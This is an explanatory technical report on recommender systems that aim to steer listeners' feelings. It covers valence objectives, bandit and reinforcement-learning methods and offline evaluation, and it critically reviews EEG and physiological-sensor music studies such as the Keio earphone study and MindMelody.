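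In the formulas below, s is the listener's estimated current state, given as valence and arousal values between −1 and 1. Item i expresses the mood e(i), and the model predicts that the listener will be in state s′(i), with valence v′(i), after hearing it. The function d gives the straight-line distance between two states, and r̂(i) is the listener's predicted rating of item i.

- Match her current state: choose the item with the smallest d(e(i), s).
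- Move towards a state g that she has chosen: choose the item with the smallest d(s′(i), g).
- Maximise valence: choose the item with the largest v′(i).
- Maximise another goal, such as ratings, subject to a floor f on valence: choose the item with the largest r̂(i) among those with v′(i) ≥ f.

Suppose a sad listener's estimated state is (−0.5, −0.3), and she has asked to feel calm and mildly content, at (0.2, −0.6). The floor is −0.35. With the invented numbers below, a different song ranks first under each objective.

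| Song | Mood it expresses | Predicted state afterwards | Predicted rating | Objective that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lament | (−0.6, −0.4) | (−0.55, −0.35) | 4.6 | Match her current state |
| Piano piece | (0.3, −0.6) | (−0.1, −0.5) | 3.8 | Move towards her chosen state |
| Dance hit | (0.9, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.4) | 2.9 | Maximise valence |
| Bittersweet ballad | (−0.2, 0.0) | (−0.3, −0.1) | 4.2 | Maximise ratings above the floor |

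Matching is the simplest of these to build because it doesn't require predicting how a song will affect the listener. *Words to Waves* (Chavali and Menezes, 2025) describes a system that infers valence and arousal from what users write about their mood, then recommends songs that closely portray that mood.

The other three objectives depend on the song's effect, which can differ from the mood it expresses. *BEAMERS* (Li, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2022) compared the mood that crowdworkers heard in each song with the change in feeling that listeners reported after it. The two matched about 49 percent of the time, which Li and colleagues call close to random. But if a match meant landing in the same quarter of the valence-arousal map, guessing would succeed only about 25 percent of the time, so the labels carried some information.

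Moving a listener towards a chosen state need not make them happier. The University of Groningen (2012) describes an affective music player that would play melancholy music to a melancholy listener who wants to stay that way. The formula also works if someone other than the listener picks the target. Kreynen (2021), in *Music Playlist Generation for Emotion Regulation*, developed a playlist generator intended for dementia care and tested it, with a fixed target of high valence, on people without dementia.

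In software, the step from reaching a target to maximising valence can be a single setting. *EmoReward* (2026) describes a method for training video generators in which a model reads valence v and arousal a from each generated video. One version of the reward measures closeness to the targets v\* and a\* in the script:

reward = ½ [(1 − |v − v\*|) + (1 − |a − a\*|)]

The default formula is the valence, v. Suppose a scene in the script is quiet and sad, with both targets at 0.2. A video that matches both targets exactly scores 1 under the closeness formula but only 0.2 under the default, where a cheerful video with a valence of 0.9 would score 0.9.

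A valence floor rules out songs that would leave the listener below a set threshold, and the system ranks the remaining songs by rating alone. The sad listener gets the ballad because it is the highest-rated song that keeps her above −0.35. Raising the floor to −0.2 gives her the piano piece, and raising it to 0 leaves only the dance hit. A strict enough floor therefore gives the same result as maximising valence.

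### A documentary or a comedy clip

Designers can also combine two goals in a weighted sum:

score = (1 − w) × stated-preference score + w × valence score

Here w is the weight on valence, between 0 and 1. Suppose the two items are a flood documentary that the user has asked for and a comedy clip. On scales from 0 to 1, the documentary scores 0.9 for stated preference and 0.35 for valence, and the clip scores 0.6 and 0.8.

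The documentary's total is 0.9 − 0.55w and the clip's is 0.6 + 0.2w. They tie at 0.68 when w = 0.4. Below that weight the user gets the documentary she asked for, and above it she gets the clip. At w = 0.5, for example, the clip scores 0.70 and the documentary 0.625.

Data on the user's feelings cannot settle what w should be, because w expresses how much pleasantness should count relative to a request. The effect of a given w also depends on how the designer scales the scores. Halving every valence score would move the tie from w = 0.4 to about 0.57. Errors in the valence estimate can change the ranking too. If the clip's true valence score were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the documentary should win at w = 0.5, but a system using 0.8 would show the clip. Errors of that size are plausible given how poorly most sensors measure one person's valence.

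A floor handles the same choice differently. A floor of 0.3 would allow the documentary, but a floor of 0.4 would exclude it, however much the user wants it. The designer could instead apply the floor to the session average. A session of the documentary followed by the clip averages 0.575, so a floor of 0.4 would allow both.

### Learning what an item will do

To predict v′(i), the system needs records of earlier plays. Each record contains the person's state and circumstances before she played an item, the item's features, and her state afterwards. A model trained on these records can estimate the result of an item she has not played in her present state.

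Li and colleagues' system shows the procedure on a small scale. They trained a separate model for each of five participants. In each training trial, a headset recorded 20 seconds of EEG, then the participant heard 25 seconds of a song and moved two sliders to report how their valence and arousal had changed. The model learned to predict the direction of each change from the song's audio and the EEG recorded before it. To use the system, a participant first said which changes they wanted. The software then checked five candidate songs and played one whose predicted changes matched. If none matched, it drew another five, and after five rounds without a match it played a song at random.

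Li and colleagues chose to predict the direction of a change in valence, rather than its amount, because changes of −0.1 and 0.1 are close as numbers but opposite in meaning, and because people were surer of the direction than of the amount. When the system predicts that several songs will improve valence, it picks one at random because it has no estimate of which would improve valence most. A system that maximises valence has to predict amounts as well.

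The labels in this study were people's own reports. A commercial system would more likely use valence estimates from a sensor, because few users would move sliders after every song. Its model would then learn the sensor's mistakes along with the real responses. If the sensor scored polite smiles as pleasure, for instance, the model would learn to find items that produce polite smiles.

Songs that no one has played yet also need starting values. In the player described by the University of Groningen, these come from musical features such as tempo, or from the listener's judgement of how positive and energetic a song makes her feel. Her bodily responses then adjust the values, so a cheerful song that has lost its effect through repetition gradually falls in the ranking.

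### Predictions for people who wear no sensor

Most users of a recommender will not wear a headset, but the system can still predict their valence from data on people who do. One method is matrix factorisation with valence responses in place of star ratings. The item bias then becomes the song's average effect on everyone, and the match between item and user vectors adjusts it for a particular person. The system can also compare the listening history of a user without a headset with the histories of those who wear one. If valence changed by 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 after a song in the three wearers whose histories are most similar to hers, the simplest prediction for her is their average, about 0.13.

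Such predictions are most reliable for an item's average effect, since averaging cancels out much of the error in individual readings. They are less reliable for responses peculiar to one user, and the system has no readings from that user to correct them. People who wear sensors may also differ from those who don't. *The BEATS Dataset* (Gutierrez Serafin, Guha and Kawsar, 2026) covers 30 people who wore a research wristband for 21 days and listened to playlists meant to promote wellbeing. Twenty-four were between 25 and 34, and none was over 49. A model trained on their data would have to extrapolate to predict a 70-year-old's response.

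Another method needs only a short session with each user. In *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* (Kondoh, Etani and colleagues, 2025), each participant rated the pleasure of three songs that had given them chills in the past and three that another participant had chosen. A model linked these six ratings to the sound of the songs, then scored 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts. The researchers ranked the songs by predicted pleasure and by similarity to the participant's own choices, and needed no sensor for this step.

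For some playlists, Kondoh and colleagues used a model to estimate pleasure from EEG electrodes in the participant's earphones. The system used each estimate to retrain a separate model, which guided the choice of the next song. These updates brought no statistically clear gain in pleasure over the same kind of playlist without them.

A system can also infer feelings from behaviour. *MeloTune* (Xu, 2026) describes an iPhone app that estimates valence and arousal from the tracks a person plays, skips, finishes or marks as favourites, and from any mood she enters. The app starts from the arousal a track's sound would suggest for an average listener and adjusts that figure for each person. It then forecasts how her state will change and updates the queue if the forecast moves away from the music that is playing. This is matching, as described above, applied to a predicted state instead of the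 current one. A listener might skip a song because it made her sad, because it bored her or because her phone rang, and Xu reports no controlled test of whether the app's estimates are right.

Behaviour seems to leave out some of what a sensor can detect. *EEG-SVRec* (2024) presents a dataset of EEG recorded while people browsed short videos, with labels for several aspects of their emotional engagement. Adding the EEG signals to recommendation models significantly improved their performance, so a system that dropped the sensor would lose some accuracy.

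### The next item or the whole session

Once a model can predict responses, the designer has to choose how far ahead the system should look. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to show in each situation. A contextual bandit, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", is a method for learning a policy that gets the best response to the next item. It observes the context x, such as the person's state and the time of day, and chooses the item with the highest expected reward r:

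choose the i that maximises E[r | x, i]

Here E stands for the average expected over many occasions. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues, 2017) explains that such a method ignores any effect today's choice has on the contexts it will face later.

Reinforcement learning in its full form takes that influence into account. It maximises a discounted sum of rewards:

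E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. A reward ten items ahead counts 35 percent as much as an immediate one when γ is 0.9, and 90 percent as much when γ is 0.99.

For example, a prank video might give a tired viewer a reward of 0.5 but leave her restless, so the next two items would bring only 0.1 each. A slow nature film might bring 0.2 and leave her relaxed, so the next two items would bring 0.5 each. A bandit compares only the immediate rewards, so it shows the prank video. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the discounted total over the three items is 1.06 if the nature film comes first and 0.67 if the prank video does. The two options tie when γ is 0.5, so a system with a lower γ would also choose the prank video.

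The effects of music seem to last long enough for this to matter. In *Directing Physiology and Mood through Music*, van der Zwaag, Janssen and Westerink (2013) tested a player that selects songs to reach a desired mood. Listeners' skin conductance stayed in the intended state for at least half an hour, which is longer than several songs.

Over a session, it also matters whether the system rewards the level of valence or the change in it. For a single choice, both give the same ranking, because subtracting the current valence shifts every item's score equally. Over several items without discounting, the changes add up to the final valence minus the starting valence. Suppose two sessions start at 0, and valence after each of three songs is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 in the first session and −0.8, −0.8 and 0.3 in the second. Both sessions earn 0.3 if the reward is the change, but if it is the level, the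 first earns 0.9 and the second −1.3. Rewarding change alone therefore doesn't penalise the second session for the low valence after its first two songs.

Kreynen's playlist generator is a small, complete example of planning ahead. It divides the map of valence and arousal into a ten-by-ten grid and places songs on it by Spotify's valence and energy values. The system moves one square at a time towards the target and plays songs from the squares it passes through. In the prototype, it earned 10 points for reaching the target, 2 for a square with one of the user's most-played songs, and 1 for a square with a saved song. The discount factor, γ, was 0.9.

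With these rewards, the system may take a detour. If the direct route takes five moves across squares that earn nothing, the target is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6 points. A route of seven moves that passes through three squares of favourites on its second, third and fourth moves is worth about 10.2 points, so the system takes the longer route. Kreynen found that the balance between the rewards was delicate, since the system might never reach the target if its reward was too small.

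Kreynen had too little data to learn how people's feelings change from one song to the next, so the prototype's planning assumes that the listener always feels what the song expresses. In the trials by Li and colleagues, that was true only about half the time. Learning how each song affects listeners in each emotional state would need far more data, and the number of combinations grows with the music library. A bandit has less to learn, so it is more practical when data are scarce, although it does not plan beyond the next item.

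### Exploration

A system that always plays the item with the highest prediction cannot correct its other predictions if they are too low. It therefore has to explore, sometimes choosing an item to collect data on it. The Affective DJ kept repeating its best song until listeners became annoyed, which shows what can happen with a small library and no exploration.

The simplest method, ε-greedy, plays the item with the highest predicted reward most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. A softmax policy gives items with higher predicted rewards a higher chance. It chooses item i with probability proportional to e^(Q(i)/T), where Q(i) is the item's predicted reward and T, the "temperature", sets how random the choice is. For two songs with predicted rewards of 0.3 and 0.1, the first has an 88 percent chance when T is 0.1 and a 55 percent chance when T is 1. Greenewald and colleagues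 use a third method, Thompson sampling. The software randomly draws one version of its model from those that are plausible given the data, then picks the best item under that version. Items with uncertain effects get more trials at first and fewer as the evidence builds up.

A bad experiment by a recommender that targets valence can leave someone feeling worse, whereas in an ordinary recommender it leads to a skipped song. The system also has the most to learn about the emotional states for which it has the least data, which may include severe distress. Kreynen rejected learning by trial and error for people with dementia because the early wrong choices could upset them. One compromise is to explore only among items predicted to keep the person above a minimum valence. This limits the harm if the predictions are roughly right, but it also prevents the system from correcting its mistake when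 it wrongly excludes an item.

### Testing a new policy on old data

Researchers can use logged data to evaluate a policy without trying it on anyone. *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* (Ameko, Boukhechba and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to recommending ways of coping with negative emotions. The data came from 114 socially anxious people who had reported which strategies they used in daily life and how well those strategies worked. The policies chose among ten strategies based on circumstances such as place, time of day and level of social anxiety.

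The log contains only the results of what people did, not of what the new policy would have recommended. Suppose an old system played a lament on 80 percent of sad evenings and a cheerful song on the other 20 percent, while the new policy would always play the cheerful song. The log covers ten such evenings. The old system played the cheerful song on two of them, and valence changed by 0.3 and 0.1.

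The direct method trains a model on the log and uses the model's predicted outcome for the cheerful song, say 0.25, as the estimate. This estimate varies little from one log to the next, but any error in the prediction is also an error in the estimate.

Inverse propensity weighting uses the recorded results instead. It takes each result where the old system made the same choice as the new policy would, and divides it by the probability that the old system would make that choice. The two cheerful evenings each count five times, because 1 / 0.2 = 5, and the estimate is (5 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.2. With the right probabilities, this method is correct on average, but it can be very unstable. If the old system had played the cheerful song on only 2 percent of evenings, each occurrence would have counted 50 times. Designers can cap the weights to make the estimate more stable, but this introduces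 some bias.

The doubly robust method starts with the model's prediction and corrects it using its weighted errors. The cheerful song did 0.05 better than predicted on one evening and 0.15 worse on the other. Multiplying these errors by 5 and averaging over the ten evenings gives a correction of −0.05, so the estimate falls from 0.25 to 0.20. With enough data, the method gives the right answer if either the model or the probabilities are right, but it can fail if both are wrong.

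Ameko and colleagues found that policies learned with the doubly robust method did significantly better than both random choice and people's actual choices. They calculated this from the log, and nobody received the recommendations. Because people had chosen their own strategies, the researchers had to estimate the probability of each choice from the recorded circumstances. If people tended to call a friend on days when they already had some hope of feeling better, and the data did not record that hope, calling a friend would look more effective than it was.

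If a recommender always shows its top item, its log contains no results for other items, so developers cannot use the log to test alternatives. A recommender can avoid this problem by making some choices at random and recording the probability of each choice.

### Deciding what caused a feeling

Even with good records, the system has to work out which item, if any, caused a change in feeling, a problem known as credit assignment. This is difficult partly because feelings carry over from one item to the next. In Masthoff and Gatt's model of satisfaction, 80 percent of a feeling may remain after the next item. At that rate, if a song lifts someone's valence from 0 to 0.5 and the next song has no effect, her valence is still 0.4 when the second song ends. A system that credits each song with the level of valence would wrongly give the second song 0.4, and one that credits each song with the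 change would wrongly give it −0.1.

Delays in collecting labels make this harder. Gutierrez Serafin and colleagues emailed listeners a one-question survey at nine in the morning or nine in the evening, asking whether a playlist had served its purpose. This minimised interruptions, but the answer could come hours after the music, and because it applied to a whole half-hour playlist, it could not show which song helped.

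Events other than the music also affect both people's feelings and the sensor readings. The same dataset contains more than 10,000 hours of recordings, of which only 262 overlap with listening. During those hours people were also working, resting or meditating, and movement and warm rooms can change the readings without any change in emotion. Participants chose when to listen. If they put on the relaxing playlist when they were already winding down, their bodies would have become calmer anyway, and a comparison with the rest of the day would overstate the music's effect.

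The right comparison is therefore with how the person would have felt without the item. Greenewald and colleagues build it into their method by splitting the expected reward into two parts:

expected reward = baseline in this context, at this time + effect of the action

The baseline is the outcome when the system does nothing, and it can change in complicated ways during the day. The effect of an action is usually simpler and steadier. Only this effect matters for choosing an action, but the system observes only the sum of the baseline and the effect.

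To isolate an action's effect, the software selects the action it ranks highest, then randomly either takes it or does nothing. Suppose it plays a song with probability ½. A listener with a headache starts the evening at a valence of −0.4. As the headache fades, she would reach −0.1 in silence and 0.05 with the song, so the song's true effect is 0.15. Comparing her valence before and after the song would give 0.45. The software instead records twice her valence after the song, or minus twice her valence after silence. These values are 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15 over many such evenings.

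The results are right on average, but each one is very noisy, because doubling the valence also doubles the influence of everything else that happened that day. If her valence typically varies by about 0.4 around zero, the software would need roughly 250 evenings to estimate the effect to within about 0.05. *RoME* (2023), a later development of the method, attributes the original method's slow learning to this variability. It recommends modelling the baseline, so that predictable ups and downs no longer count as noise, and pooling data across users.

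Greenewald and colleagues tested their method on data from HeartSteps, an app that encouraged people to walk and randomised whether to send each suggestion. In that app, doing nothing meant sending no message, but the equivalent for a music service is less obvious. The service could compare its choices with silence to test whether music helps at all, or with the songs an ordinary recommender would have played to test whether ranking by valence adds anything. A company could honestly report a large effect compared with silence even if its system did no better than the playlist the user already had.

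### From a headband to a list of tracks

*EE-Motion* (Roccotelli, Aghilar and colleagues, November 2026) presents a web platform that handles every step from EEG recording to music ranking. A visitor chooses up to ten favourite tracks on the website and puts on a Muse 2, a consumer headband with four electrodes. Two sit on the forehead, at AF7 on the left and AF8 on the right, and two sit near the ears. The browser connects directly to the headband, without extra software.

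Each electrode supplies 256 readings a second, and the system works with the latest four seconds. It checks for faulty channels, filters out frequencies below 1 and above 40 cycles a second, and calculates the strength, or power, of different brain rhythms. It then averages 20 successive results to smooth out brief jumps. Two formulas turn the forehead signals into emotional indices:

asymmetry = log(alpha power at AF8 / alpha power at AF7)

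arousal index = (beta power at AF7 + beta power at AF8) / (alpha power at AF7 + alpha power at AF8)

The first index is the frontal alpha asymmetry from the previous section, written as a single logarithm. The second, the arousal index, divides beta power by alpha power, each summed over the two electrodes. Beta is a faster rhythm than alpha, at 13 to 30 cycles a second, and tends to be stronger when people are alert. If beta power is 6 and 5 at the two electrodes and alpha power is 10 and 12, the arousal index is (6 + 5) / (10 + 12), or 0.5.

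The system converts each index to a coordinate between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into that range. Using the same curve for everyone suits anonymous visitors with no history, but someone whose asymmetry is always low could then get a low valence coordinate in any mood. Roccotelli and colleagues describe the indices as physiological proxies and do not present them as validated measures of emotion.

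The ranking step combines the coordinates with the visitor's taste. Every track already has a vector from a trained recommender and an inferred valence and arousal. The system averages the vectors of the chosen favourites to represent the visitor, so it does not have to retrain the recommender for her. It then scores the catalogue using this average and the live coordinates, and shows the top ten tracks. Visitors can choose between a recommender that learns from a network of links between items and one that learns from the order in which people played tracks.

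The live signal is an input to this ranking. Roccotelli and colleagues want recommendations to fit the listener's immediate state, which is the matching objective. The system does not predict how she will feel after a track or favour tracks that raise her valence. A visitor without a headband can drag a cursor across the map instead. If she puts it where she would like to be, she is using the same software to try to reach a chosen state, although it still relies on each track's mood rather than its expected effect on her.

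The evaluation covers speed and ranking accuracy. On a laptop, each cycle took less than 125 milliseconds, fast enough to keep up with coordinates that arrive eight times a second. Accuracy was measured with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant tracks appear near the top of a list of ten. The network-based recommender scored 0.0231 in its live version and 0.0236 in its ordinary one, and the order-based recommender scored 0.0164 and 0.0148. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the live input did not detectably harm the rankings. Roccotelli and colleagues do not report any change in listeners' mood, and the system's speed does not depend on whether the valence coordinate reflects how the listener felt.

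## What experiments show about steering feelings with recommendations

Roccotelli and colleagues built software that ranks music using a live brain signal, but they did not report whether it made listeners feel better. Testing that requires comparing music chosen with the signal to music chosen without it. The studies that have tried to steer feelings using sensors are small and mostly short. The large experiments have been on social media feeds and used no bodily sensors.

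### The Keio earphone study

Kondoh and colleagues, at Keio University in Japan, wanted to give people more musical chills, the goosebumps or shivers that can accompany intense enjoyment of music. They recruited 24 people, with an average age of 24, who each supplied three songs that had given them chills before. In the laboratory, each person heard 90 seconds of each of their own songs and three songs supplied by another participant. They pressed a key whenever they felt a chill and rated their pleasure from 0 to 100 after each song. Earphones with an electrode in each ear canal recorded their EEG. People's own songs produced an average of 20.7 chills and a pleasure rating of 86.1, compared with 6.7 and 57.1 for the other participant's songs.

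The researchers then built two models for each person. The audio model predicts pleasure from the sound of a song, and it had only six rated songs to learn from. The EEG model, or decoder, estimates the probability p that the person is listening to one of her own songs, and the system treats that probability as a measure of pleasure. To put it on the same scale as her ratings, the software places it between the lowest and highest ratings she gave:

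decoded pleasure = lowest rating + p × (highest rating − lowest rating)

If her ratings ran from 45 to 95, a probability of 0.7 would become a decoded pleasure of 80.

The system used the audio model to rank the 7,225 chart songs for each person, who then heard four playlists in random order. Two playlists drew on the top of the ranking to give pleasure, and two drew on the bottom and were meant to give little. In each pair, one playlist kept the original ranking and the other used EEG updates. After every song in the updated playlist, the software added the pleasure decoded from the EEG to the audio model's data as if it were a new rating, retrained the model and ranked all the songs again.

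Each playlist had seven songs of 90 seconds. The first came from the middle of the ranking and served as a baseline, so the chill counts below cover only the other six songs, or nine minutes of music. The pleasure rating covers the whole playlist.

| Playlist | Songs drawn from | Average chills | Average pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pleasure, with EEG updates | Top 72 | 10.5 | 69.5 |
| High pleasure, without EEG updates | Top 432 | 9.5 | 60.1 |
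| Low pleasure, without EEG updates | Bottom 432 | 6.3 | 51.1 |
| Low pleasure, with EEG updates | Bottom 72 | 4.9 | 49.2 |

These averages come from 20 people, after Kondoh and colleagues excluded four others. Two did not show a clearly stronger response to their own songs, one had decoded pleasure that stayed at 0.9 or above throughout three playlists, and one had EEG that was too noisy. The results therefore describe people for whom the equipment and the decoder worked reasonably well.

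The first two rows differ by one chill and 9.4 points of pleasure, which is what the EEG updates might have added. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for pleasure runs from −3.6 to 22.5 points, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or a slight loss. After correction for comparing six pairs of playlists, the p-value was 0.24 for chills and 0.44 for pleasure. Responses varied so much from person to person that a study would need about 70 participants to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 9.4 points, even without that correction.

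The significant results came from comparisons with the low-pleasure playlists. People had more chills with the EEG-updated pleasure playlist than with the EEG-updated low-pleasure playlist, and rated it about 20 points higher for pleasure. They also reported higher valence and less stress after it. So the whole system can produce a playlist that people enjoy more than one designed to be unrewarding, but a music service would not offer an unrewarding playlist. The comparison also does not separate the EEG's contribution from the audio model's.

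Kondoh and colleagues argue that the EEG did contribute, because the EEG-updated playlist beat the low-pleasure playlists on many measures, while the version without updates beat them only on excitement and absorption. This is weak evidence, because one playlist can reach significance and another narrowly miss it when the two are almost equally good. On valence, for example, the EEG-updated playlist averaged 68.8 and the version without updates 62.3, but the direct comparison had a p-value of 0.74. The most favourable direct comparison was on how much people preferred the playlist, where the EEG-updated one led by 14.9 points, but the p-value was still 0.12 after correction.

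The two pleasure playlists also drew on different parts of the ranking. With EEG updates, the software picked each song at random from the current top 72. Without them, it picked from a fixed top 432. The researchers wanted to give both playlists the same number of possible songs, since six picks with 72 candidates each make 432. But the songs picked without updates had an average rank of about 216, compared with about 36 for those picked with updates. If the audio model predicts pleasure reasonably well, the EEG-updated playlist had an advantage that didn't come from the EEG. Drawing both playlists from the top 72 would have removed that advantage.

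### Pleasure or familiarity?

The decoder learned from recordings made while listeners heard their own songs and while they heard someone else's. Listeners did enjoy their own songs more, so the labels are related to pleasure. But they also knew those songs, could anticipate the next bar and may have associated them with people or places. A decoder that detected only recognition could tell the two sets of recordings apart just as well. It might still choose enjoyable music, because people often like what they know, but it would rate a new song that delighted a listener too low and an old hit she was tired of too high.

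Kondoh and colleagues conclude that the decoder can capture neural signals associated with pleasure from music. They point out that both sets of songs came through the same earphones, which should reduce false signals caused by sound vibrating through the skull, but this does not make the songs equally familiar. The limitations they list include the lack of measures such as skin conductance, the inability of two electrodes to locate the source of a signal, and possible fatigue, but not familiarity. They could test whether familiarity affects the results by adding songs that people know but dislike and new songs that they turn out to love, then checking whether the decoder's output follows the ratings.

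The decoder's reported accuracy may also be too high. It classified 73.6 percent of the test set correctly, but the researchers had cut each recording into four-second windows that overlapped by half, then put a random tenth of the windows in the test set. This allows data leakage, because a test window can share two seconds of signal with a training window. The researchers also shuffled the labels 1,000 times for each person, and the real decoder did better than the shuffled versions. But shuffling gives neighbouring windows unrelated labels, so the shuffled versions could not benefit from the overlap as the real one could. Testing on whole songs left out of the training data would be more informative.

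During the playlists, decoded pleasure was higher with EEG updates than without them, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kondoh and colleagues take this as evidence that the feedback improved the choice of songs. But the system used the same decoder to choose those songs, so higher decoded pleasure does not show that people enjoyed them more. For the two playlists without updates, decoded pleasure was 0.024 lower for the high-pleasure playlist than for the low-pleasure one, while people rated the high-pleasure one nine points higher. Both differences could be due to chance, so they do not prove the decoder wrong, but they are a reason to rely on the ratings instead.

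### What the university announced

The EEG-updated pleasure playlist had the highest averages for chills and pleasure, but the difference between the two pleasure playlists was not significant. Keio University's press release, *Chill Brain-Music Interface* (2026), presents a much clearer result. It says the study "conclusively demonstrated" that the EEG-updated playlist was more effective than the others. It also says the system outperformed methods based on sound alone, like those of current streaming services, but that claim would need a significant difference between the two pleasure playlists.

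The playlist without EEG updates was also a poor substitute for a streaming service. Its model learned from six songs rated by one person, whereas a large service can draw on years of listening by millions of people. An EEG-updated playlist that outperformed that playlist would not necessarily outperform a streaming service's recommendations.

Keio University also suggests that the system could help people in mental distress who hesitate to seek psychiatric care. The study did not specifically recruit people in distress or measure how participants felt in the following days. The EEG-updated playlist scored 63.1 on stress reduction and the version without updates scored 53.3, but this difference was also not significant.

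According to the paper's disclosure, all of its authors work for VIE, the company that makes the EEG earphones. The press release does not mention the company. The authors' employment is another reason to want a larger study by a group with no stake in the product, though it does not make the data wrong.

### Earlier attempts to close the loop

In a closed loop, the system uses a person's measured response to one item to choose the next. Researchers were building closed-loop music players long before the Keio study. *Tune in to your emotions* (Janssen, van den Broek and Westerink, 2011) describes one that selects songs from a listener's own collection to improve mood. It measures skin temperature, which needs only a small, cheap sensor.

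Janssen and colleagues had their software target a bodily state rather than infer emotions from the body, because earlier attempts to infer them had performed poorly. If pleasant moods go with cooler skin, the software can pick songs that have cooled the listener's skin in the past, without estimating how she feels. The designers still have to be right about the link between temperature and mood.

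They checked that link in a laboratory with 24 people. Everyone first heard eight minutes of neutral meditation music. A random half then heard eight minutes of songs they had chosen because the songs always put them in a very good mood, while the others heard a sad cello piece. On a mood questionnaire, the first group averaged 3.46 and the second 2.19. The sad music went with much warmer skin, at 0.92 standard deviations above each person's own average, compared with 0.21 in the first group.

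Janssen and colleagues concluded that songs that lower skin temperature should raise valence. Skin was cooler with the pleasant music than with the other kind, but it was warmer than people's own average with both, so the check does not show that pleasant music cools the skin. The pleasant songs were also familiar, and probably more exciting than a slow cello piece. Excitement can narrow the blood vessels in the hands, as stress does, so a player that chose songs to lower skin temperature might choose ones that made the listener tense.

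Janssen and colleagues tested the full player in trials lasting several weeks, while people did their normal work. They collected responses to songs on different days, trained a model for each person, and then tested whether songs chosen by the model produced the intended state. They report that the models worked despite noisy conditions and large differences between people.

Two members of the team also worked on the next study, in which van der Zwaag and colleagues trained models of how songs changed skin conductance in ten people. In an office, they played each person the songs that had most raised or most lowered that person's skin conductance. Skin conductance and mood both moved in the intended direction. Comparing two opposite selections is a sound way to show that a system can steer feelings, but this music player steered people towards feeling energised or calm rather than towards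 feeling better.

Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues (2019), in *A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation*, used software to compose music instead of choosing it from a library. The software uses a valence value and an arousal value to set the tempo, pitch, loudness, rhythm and harmony. When 11 people rated how the music made them feel, their ratings followed the arousal setting (a typical correlation of 0.74) more closely than the valence setting (0.52).

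Five men then tried the full loop while wearing a 14-electrode headset. For about three minutes, the system recorded their EEG as they heard happy, sad and neutral music, and it trained a decoder to tell happy from sad. The happy music was fast and the sad music slow, so the decoder could succeed by detecting arousal alone. It was right 58 percent of the time in the first session and 65 percent in the second, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After the training, the decoder's output controlled the music, and the men had 30 seconds at a time to make it happier or sadder using any mental strategy. All five said they had recalled emotional memories or imagined future events.

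Here the listener steered the music, which is the reverse of what a recommender does. Ehrlich and colleagues judged success by the decoder's own score, compared with its level in the 15 seconds of rest before each attempt. Three of the five men shifted the score significantly in at least one direction, by a lenient standard (p below 0.1). The researchers asked about mood before each session but did not use reported feelings to judge success. They describe no control group, such as people hearing music driven by someone else's brain signals, and they acknowledge that tension in the face or neck may have affected the signal. Their results suggest that some people can learn to move such a score on purpose, but not that the music improved anyone's mood.

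The test of the playlist generator that Kreynen developed at Delft University of Technology had a better comparison and used no sensor. In an online experiment with 22 people, one group heard playlists planned to bring them to a valence above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the control group heard their preferred music in random order. The first group reported significantly higher valence at the end.

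Among the earlier systems, this study gives the most direct evidence that choosing songs for valence can beat an ordinary alternative. But with only 22 people divided between two groups, a difference in their starting moods could account for part of the difference at the end. People who hear one cheerful song after another may also guess the experiment's purpose and report feeling cheerful. If the effect is real, the generator achieved it with ready-made mood labels for each song, so a wearable sensor would have to improve on that result to be useful.

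### MindMelody

A more recent closed loop generates new music in response to EEG. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MindMelody*, describe a system with four steps. A decoder estimates valence and arousal from the listener's EEG. A language model then looks up advice in a collection of about 1,000 entries on music therapy and the psychology of music, and writes a plan that covers tempo, texture and changes in loudness. A music generator produces a ten-second clip from the plan and the EEG estimates. Finally, the system measures the listener again and sets the next target:

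next target = current state + α × (desired state − current state)

The step size α lies between 0 and 1. If the listener's estimated valence is 0.4, the desired value is 0.8 and α is 0.5, the target for the next clip is 0.6. The system therefore moves towards the desired value in stages, as a therapist might, instead of starting with the most cheerful clip available.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the parts of their system separately. The decoder distinguished high from low valence with 76.8 percent accuracy on recordings of people absent from its training data. In one of the tests of how well the music matched the plan, a separate model estimated the emotion expressed in each clip, and the full system came closer to its target than simpler versions did. This test did not measure the music's effect on listeners.

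In a pilot study, each participant tried the full system, two simpler versions and a playlist chosen by a person, in random order and without knowing which was which. Valence rose by an average of 0.22 with the full system and 0.18 with the human-chosen playlist. Participants rated the full system slightly more helpful (4.18 out of 5, against 4.01) but the human-chosen music more natural (4.34 against 4.12).

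The order and the concealment were well designed, but Zhang and colleagues estimated valence from EEG before and after the music rather than from participants' own ratings, so they judged the outcome with the same kind of signal that controlled the system. If the decoder tends to score some other effect of music as pleasure, such as relaxed muscles or attention to a steady beat, the system can raise the estimate by producing more of that effect. They also do not state how many people took part, so readers cannot tell whether a difference of 0.04 is larger than chance would produce. The helpfulness ratings are better evidence because they came from the listeners, but they show only a narrow lead over a playlist that needs no headset. Zhang and colleagues say that the pilot does not establish any therapeutic effect.

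### What people watch and how they feel

The music studies don't show how well ordinary recommenders already serve people's feelings by using clicks and watch time. If people reliably liked and finished the videos or songs that felt pleasant, measuring valence would add little. *EEG-SVRec* provides data on this question for short videos. Thirty students watched videos on a phone while wearing an EEG cap, and they could press a like button or swipe to the next video at any time. After each session of about 15 minutes, they saw the beginning of every video again and rated it from 1 to 5 on valence, arousal, interest, immersion, and how good it looked and sounded. The dataset contains 3,657 viewings of 2,636 videos.

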